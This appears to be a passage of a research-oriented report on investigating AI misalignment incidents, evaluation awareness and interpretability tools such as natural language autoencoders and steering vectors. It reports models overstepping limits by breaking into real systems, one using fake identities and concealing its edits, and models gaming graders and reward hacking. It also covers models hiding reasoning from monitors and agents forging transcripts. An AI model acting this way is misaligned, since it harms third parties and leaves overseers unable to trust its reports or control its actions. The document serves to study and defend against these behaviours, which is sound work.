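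An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped that plan, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A reminder about the limits of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

As in the Gemini case, clear information changed the model's behaviour. But Gemini had received two conflicting instructions, while Mythos 5 partly caused its own uncertainty by repeatedly explaining away good evidence about its situation. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but concluded that its confidence was not well justified and questioned whether that confidence was entirely genuine.

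### White-box evidence of doubt

The two white-box tools were natural language autoencoders, which can produce made-up details, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 steps, and in 44 of them the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, even though the model had written no such words.

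The template-lens difference is small, but it comes from a comparison with a control. Anthropic reports no similar comparison for the 44 steps, such as the rate in an actual simulation, so the 19% could reflect hidden doubt or the tool's ordinary error rate.

The investigators also looked for signs that the model was rationalising when it called its actions harmless. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers. Some descriptions mentioned building a justification for continuing, but Anthropic points out that these might only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

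Anthropic says the white-box results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest a gap between what the model said and its internal state. Those results alone would not have justified changing the diagnosis. The comparison with separate copies and the edited records are much stronger evidence, and neither requires access to activations.

The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor meant to catch such behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read the full record, but about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning. This effect matters to an overseer whether or not the model intended it. She can run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ.

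### Similar behaviour with different explanations

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. After its assigned target shut down, it broke into an outside party's system, and it stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model had judged only 31% that way.

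When the investigators told this model that it had treated the two kinds of evidence unequally and asked whether that was biased, it always agreed at least partly. The question was leading, and a model that agrees with any criticism would give the same answer. But Mythos 5 admitted bias about its own record in only about 23% of answers, so agreement was not automatic.

The model's decision to stop offers little reassurance, because when the investigators replayed up to ten steps from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. When they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never stopped. When they added an approved way to abandon an impossible task, the model always used it within four steps once its target had shut down. It apparently kept looking for targets partly because it had no approved way to give up.

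The autoencoder gave little further evidence of a motive. The investigators asked the model what it would do if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 answers, the model said that it would not proceed but then continued anyway, and the autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalising in ten of these. The investigators found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but only 15 answers to this question both rejected proceeding and stopped. At a rate of ten in 210, there would be about an even chance of finding no sign in 15 answers, so the comparison is weak evidence.

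Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's web application, downloading and altering user records, because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real and stated this in 89% of its answers, but in 75% of its answers it also stated that it was authorised to access the system.

The investigators could therefore test one belief at a time. When they added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against the target in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, with most of those actions limited to reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic concludes that the model's behaviour depended on believing it had permission, and that the model was reckless not to check. When asked who had granted permission, the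 model conceded every time that it had none. Anthropic reports no white-box evidence for this case, but the edits make its explanation the most convincing of the three.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system and read one person's private information. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but the command to do so did not work. In its reasoning, it almost always treated the systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic examined this case less thoroughly and finds it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

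These explanations led to changes that an operator can make without deciding how sincere Mythos 5 was. Anthropic had trained the released version without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish, which it now considers a mistake. An intermediate version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

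### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Mythos 5 was also the main model in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person responsible into accepting it. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had what it needed and still broke the rules.

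When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. By contrast, in the four incidents Anthropic had examined, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. Mythos 5 was deceiving people outside the test to complete its task, though, which does not show that it was also trying to mislead AISI. In August, AISI said it could not be certain to what extent the model thought it was in a fictional scenario.

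AISI investigated that question over the following months. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the test and asked the model about the limits of its task. It often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An honest mistake about the simulation would not explain those attacks. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

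Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day. It reports that Mythos 5's unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", a stronger verdict than Anthropic gave in its first account of the other incidents.

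XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could have come from better training, in which case it should carry over to real use, or from the models' awareness that they were being tested, in which case it may not.

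When Anthropic simulated the incidents in September, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only when they said that the environment was fake, which it was. Believing that nothing was real seems to have made the models behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The same belief could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

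Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output includes a claim that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because the incidents show that such claims can be wrong, though it means accepting some false alarms from models that correctly recognise a harmless exercise.

### Who investigates the developer

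Anthropic trained the models, chose the tests and judged the models' motives. AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it was also examining an incident in its own testing system.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed in July that outside researchers investigate the most serious incidents. The Decoder reports that a central question would be what "motives" lay behind a model's actions. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from other periods and to employees who may share confidential information.

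This agreement was useful before METR had reached any conclusions. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering material for METR, and this led it to discover the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case of similar or worse severity.

Other outside reviews have had much less access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find weaknesses in its argument, but they would struggle to discover evidence the developer left out.

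METR also examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR could not query the model most involved, so it could not rerun that model from an edited record. It relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and judged one of that model's analyses substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

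Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so others can check its interpretation of the written reasoning, but checking its readings of the activations requires access to the model. The company's change of diagnosis counts somewhat in its favour, because its first diagnosis was more flattering to its models.

### Cases without a known answer

In the sandbagging game, the researchers could check the investigators' verdict by entering Cedar's password. No such check exists for Mythos 5, so if the autoencoder indicates that the model doubted the simulation, nobody can confirm whether it did. Investigators can look for agreement between methods, as Anthropic did, but the methods may share errors. Anthropic used language models to classify much of the evidence and could not check every classification by hand. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a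 model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account.

The investigators knew what had happened before they chose their questions, as did the researchers who tried more methods on Cedar after the game. A blind comparison of incident records with innocent ones would be more convincing.

Investigators can rerun a model from the same moment hundreds of times with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a human suspect. Such replays showed that the research model's decision to stop was unusual, which the original record alone could not have shown. Replays are an imperfect substitute for the incident because simulated replies may look wrong, and a replay that starts late already has the harmful steps in its record.

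Real incidents can reveal gaps in testing that planted flaws would not. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within its limits. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

These cases don't show how often models conceal things from their overseers. They came to light because the models left visible traces, such as the unusual network traffic that alerted AISI. A model that hid its actions successfully would be missing from the sample, so even many incidents without such concealment would be weak evidence that it is rare.

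## Checks for unspoken reasoning before and after release

Anthropic's investigators at least knew which of Mythos 5's actions they had to explain. Before a release, an overseer may have only good test results and must decide whether to trust them.

Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Both figures agree with Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, but 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test.

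### Fourteen steering vectors

The figures come from 100 invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but more than 80% of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test.

The researchers tried 14 steering vectors, four of which they made from pairs of short texts. In one pair, the first text described the assistant being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described it talking with a user. Subtracting the model's activations at the end of the second text from those at the end of the first gave a vector for "this is a test". The other ten vectors were components of a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests during training, and the researchers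 found the other six through less systematic searches.

They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction at every token of the model's response. All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some had no effect on its actions, most of the rest produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

The well-known figure is therefore the largest of 14 results. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by trial and error to find the biggest effect that left the model coherent, and another strength would have given another rate. The experiment shows that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising tests, but it can't establish what the score would have been if the model had believed the scenarios were real.

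The effect also varied from one set of tests to another:

| Test | Mentioned a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, highest steered rate | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 was better aligned than its predecessor and that evaluation awareness explained only part of its improvement. The research sabotage results support this well. The first row supports it less, because chance could easily produce the gap between 9 and 11 misaligned responses in 100.

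Nanda and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic is more cautious and notes that recognising a test might just remind a model of its principles. Under either explanation, the score is a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use, but only the first would count as concealment.

### Ruling out side effects

A steered model may misbehave because it no longer suspects a test or because the steering has damaged it. To distinguish these causes, the researchers also steered with ten random components of the sparse autoencoder at the same strength. The random components reduced talk of tests less than the original vectors did and produced no misaligned actions. This is a good control for the ten vectors that came from the autoencoder, but a weaker one for the four that came from pairs of texts, because the researchers did not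 scale those four to the same length.

The researchers also discarded garbled responses, though a model can lose some of its judgement and still write clearly. In one scenario, the model works for a company that has improperly shared trade techniques with students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the incriminating files without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the "testing" direction, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without comment. Anthropic takes this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually reason about it first, so the steering may have weakened the model's reasoning or made it take every available action.

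A vector can also affect more than its label suggests. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might make a model less suspicious of fraud as well as of tests. Anthropic cannot rule out such mixed effects, but considers them less likely because the paired texts contain nothing about good or bad conduct. In another scenario, suppressing the same component led the model to train a classifier on user data marked "do not use", while writing that this violated company policy. The model still recognised the rule, so lost understanding does not explain its behaviour, though lost caution might.

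One check did not use steering, so no intervention could have caused its result. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that did not mention a test. The activity of the four components that had grown during training was slightly better than chance at predicting which of these responses were misaligned.

Another method exaggerates whatever changed between two versions of a model. It uses logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token:

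amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5 itself, and setting it to 1 doubles the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often sooner. In one case it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not. It also became blunter, sometimes offering mistaken users a "reality check", probably because training had reduced flattery. An operator could use this bluntness as an early warning that the next round of training might make the model rude, while an overseer would be more interested in the mentions of tests.

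An overseer who wanted firmer evidence could test whether steering had damaged the model's ordinary abilities. She could also rewrite the scenarios to be more convincing and run them without steering. If misbehaviour rose about as much as it did with steering, side effects of the steering would be an unlikely explanation. An operator who steers a model to repair a fault has an easier job, since she can check on new inputs whether the fault is gone and everything else still works.

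### From an activation to text and back

Steering lets researchers test a suspicion they already have. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, can also give them new ones, because they describe an activation without needing a question about it.

The researchers run the target model on a text and record its activation, h, at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt to write a description, with h inserted at a placeholder in the middle of the prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only that description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.

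Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the true activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes descriptions like those that led to the closest reconstruction more likely.

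Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The initial training on Claude's summaries reaches 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to 0.6–0.8.

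To produce the summaries, Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginning of a text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict the next words. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating one model's guess about which features another model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

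### A reply in Russian and a rigged calculator

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, in an audit that dealt with ordinary faults as well as possible deception.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user who mentioned vodka received a reply in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it and rarely mentioned any others.

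This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The researchers had not thought of this fault before using the tool, and they could confirm it from the data without having to trust the tool.

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. An operator would want to know why the model ignored the tool's answer, while an overseer would also want to know whether it meant to deceive the user.

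The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked the source of the answer with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how sparse-autoencoder components contribute to an output. An early component for numbers ending in 91 outweighed a later one for numbers ending in 92. This is good evidence about where the answer came from, but much weaker evidence about intention, because the tool could have missed deception at earlier tokens.

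The evidence of intent is weakest in the cheating case from Claude Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The autoencoder described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader.

The researchers tested a related idea on Opus 4.6 in a toy setting. They asked for an odd number but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then edited the autoencoder's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, so the descriptions had captured something that affected the answer. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes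 in the prompt and did not recur in the public version of the service. Success with odd numbers also doesn't show what Mythos Preview intended.

### Measuring what the model does not say

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the autoencoder to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

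Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware of being tested in 16% of the coding tests that gave it a chance to do something destructive, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if the tool indicates awareness at any one of 50 tokens. If the tool did so wrongly at one token in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware through error alone. The low figure for real conversations shows that errors are rarer than that in ordinary chat, but they could be more common on benchmark questions. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may recognise a benchmark's style and name it even if the target model inferred nothing from it.

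Nobody can observe the model's belief, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it and checked whether the measure changed as expected. They compared tests with real use, and they also steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness on six tests. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all six. The steering results show that the autoencoder can detect the direction the researchers added, but they can't show that this direction amounts to a belief.

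Rewriting the prompts is a better check because it does not intervene on the activations. The researchers rewrote one multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 rewritten tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

In the blackmail scenario, the measure found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss one remark in a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the remark did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests with each other, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in one.

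Researchers considered asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. But a model might work this out only when asked, and a deceptive one might lie. An operator debugging a cooperative model would not need to worry about lying, and could ask first and use the more resource-intensive tool later.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour much. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, this awareness has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

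### An audit without the training data

An automated audit tested the autoencoder on a problem with a known answer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective like the one in Anthropic's 2025 game. It had learnt from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The investigating agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases.

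Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even with other interpretability tools. Winning agents typically got the model to show one of its habits and found descriptions that linked the habit to known reward-model biases.

The autoencoder did not help agents find significantly more habits. The introspection adapter had roughly the opposite results on a similar model, so the two tools might complement each other.

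The autoencoder was of no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, and they often found the documents almost immediately. When the agents could also search data from later training, they did worse, because they expected the cause to be there and searched the wrong part. A developer can usually search its own data, so the autoencoder is more useful to an outside overseer who cannot.

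The experiment's setup helped the autoencoder in two ways. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found signs of reward-model bias, and versions trained at a later layer did not mention the concept. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. That was reasonable, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, and the researchers finalized the new rules after checking them on 22 reports.

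The successes are also hard to interpret because the verbaliser began as a copy of the target model, so it had also learnt from the invented documents. When it mentions reward-model biases, it may be reading them from the activation or drawing on its own training. Either can help an auditor expose the hidden objective, but finding out what the model was thinking at that moment requires distinguishing the two, which the audit doesn't do.

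### When the description is false

Natural language autoencoders often invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. For a couplet about a rabbit, another quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the claims in the descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text's subject. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify which claims were false.

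The share of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. This supports the central objection in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, that rewarding reconstruction does not discourage false statements. In Chalnev's independent version of the method, the descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify an activation and still leave out information the activation contains.

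*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same objection in its title. The verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together, and a description only has to be useful to the reconstructor, so it could in principle carry information in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This makes a private code unlikely, but the descriptions could still be false.

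All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. Claims about the model's thinking are harder to check, though researchers can sometimes test them by intervening. In the couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted the change into a steering vector, and got the intended kind of ending about half the time. It is harder to predict what a model would do differently if someone edited out its wish to mislead a grader, since several motives could lead to the same action.

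Other groups have begun to test and improve these tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies existing autoencoders to lightly retrained versions of the models they were built for. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The paper also subtracts an original model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. Describing the difference revealed the word for most of these versions. The secret words were already known, so the descriptions could be checked. An overseer could use the method only if she had the original model.

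*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a way to make verbalisers invent less by training them on preferences between descriptions. A small model trained this way decoded larger models' activations better than verbalisers built from those larger models. If this result holds in audits, overseers would not need to rely on a copy of the model they distrust.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and real audits often involve longer ones.

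### Written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Reading what a model writes while it works takes much less effort. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, but warned that it might stop working and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations to measure how well such monitoring works, and in March 2026 OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor.

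By September, that had changed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. In one evaluation, according to Gizmodo, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* adds that the model had become much better at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it wrote.

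OpenAI based these findings largely on tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not mean that the model routinely hides its intentions. OpenAI also saw no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Still, good behaviour is harder to interpret when overseers can see less of the reasoning behind it.

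New model designs could make unspoken reasoning a bigger problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

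Written reasoning remains useful in the meantime. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that OpenAI believes its current monitor, which was not running at the time, would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. But agents can also forge these records. In the same incident, METR found small, successful forgeries by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

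Unspoken reasoning also makes debugging harder for operators, even if their models conceal nothing. If a newer model does most of a calculation internally and gets it wrong, someone debugging it will see the wrong answer but not the steps that led to it.

### Monitors that read activations

The decline of written reasoning is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it as it happens.

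The team's two main practical aims are to monitor misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents such as those involving Mythos 5. The first aim mainly serves an overseer. The second serves both an operator, who needs to know the cause of a fault to repair it, and an overseer, who needs to know it to judge whether the fault could appear elsewhere.

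Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, given the rate of false claims in the autoencoder's descriptions and the shortage of real cases to test a monitor on. Nanda favours a two-stage arrangement in which a probe that needs little compute first flags a case. A verbaliser could then be used to suggest what the probe had detected.

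Goodfire is pursuing this as well as Anthropic. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models engage in reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it properly. The company, which sells interpretability products, used the signal to train probes that can detect reward hacking at scale as it happens. For an operator, reward hacking is a common training fault, and she can often confirm an alarm by looking at the code the model wrote. An overseer would need to know whether the probes also detect cheating that the code does not reveal.

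Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course a year before Anthropic's. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems. They choose problems that interpretability researchers can solve better than others, and measure progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda favoured proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger safety problem and have checkable results. He cited the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as one of his inspirations. Its method was simple compared with a full account of the network, and the most basic of its vectors required only two sentences and a subtraction.

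Both teams have therefore given up full understanding as their main aim, but they favour different kinds of tool. Anthropic is investing in verbalisers, whose workings nobody can trace, and accepts that it must check their output by other means. Google DeepMind prefers to start with the simplest method that might work, as it did when it explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by rewording the prompt. This approach suits debugging especially well because anyone can check whether a repair worked. The proxy tasks for deception need models with known secrets, so the doubts about model organisms apply to these tasks too.

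AISI's *Technical primer*, published in December 2026, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition covers simple mistakes as well as unauthorised strategies, so one monitor could serve both users. But the two could interfere with each other's work. An operator with a probe for reward hacking may be tempted to train the model until the alarms stop. The model may then have stopped cheating or learnt to cheat without setting off the probe, and an overseer who relies on the same probe could not tell which. She would need a second detector that nobody had used in training.
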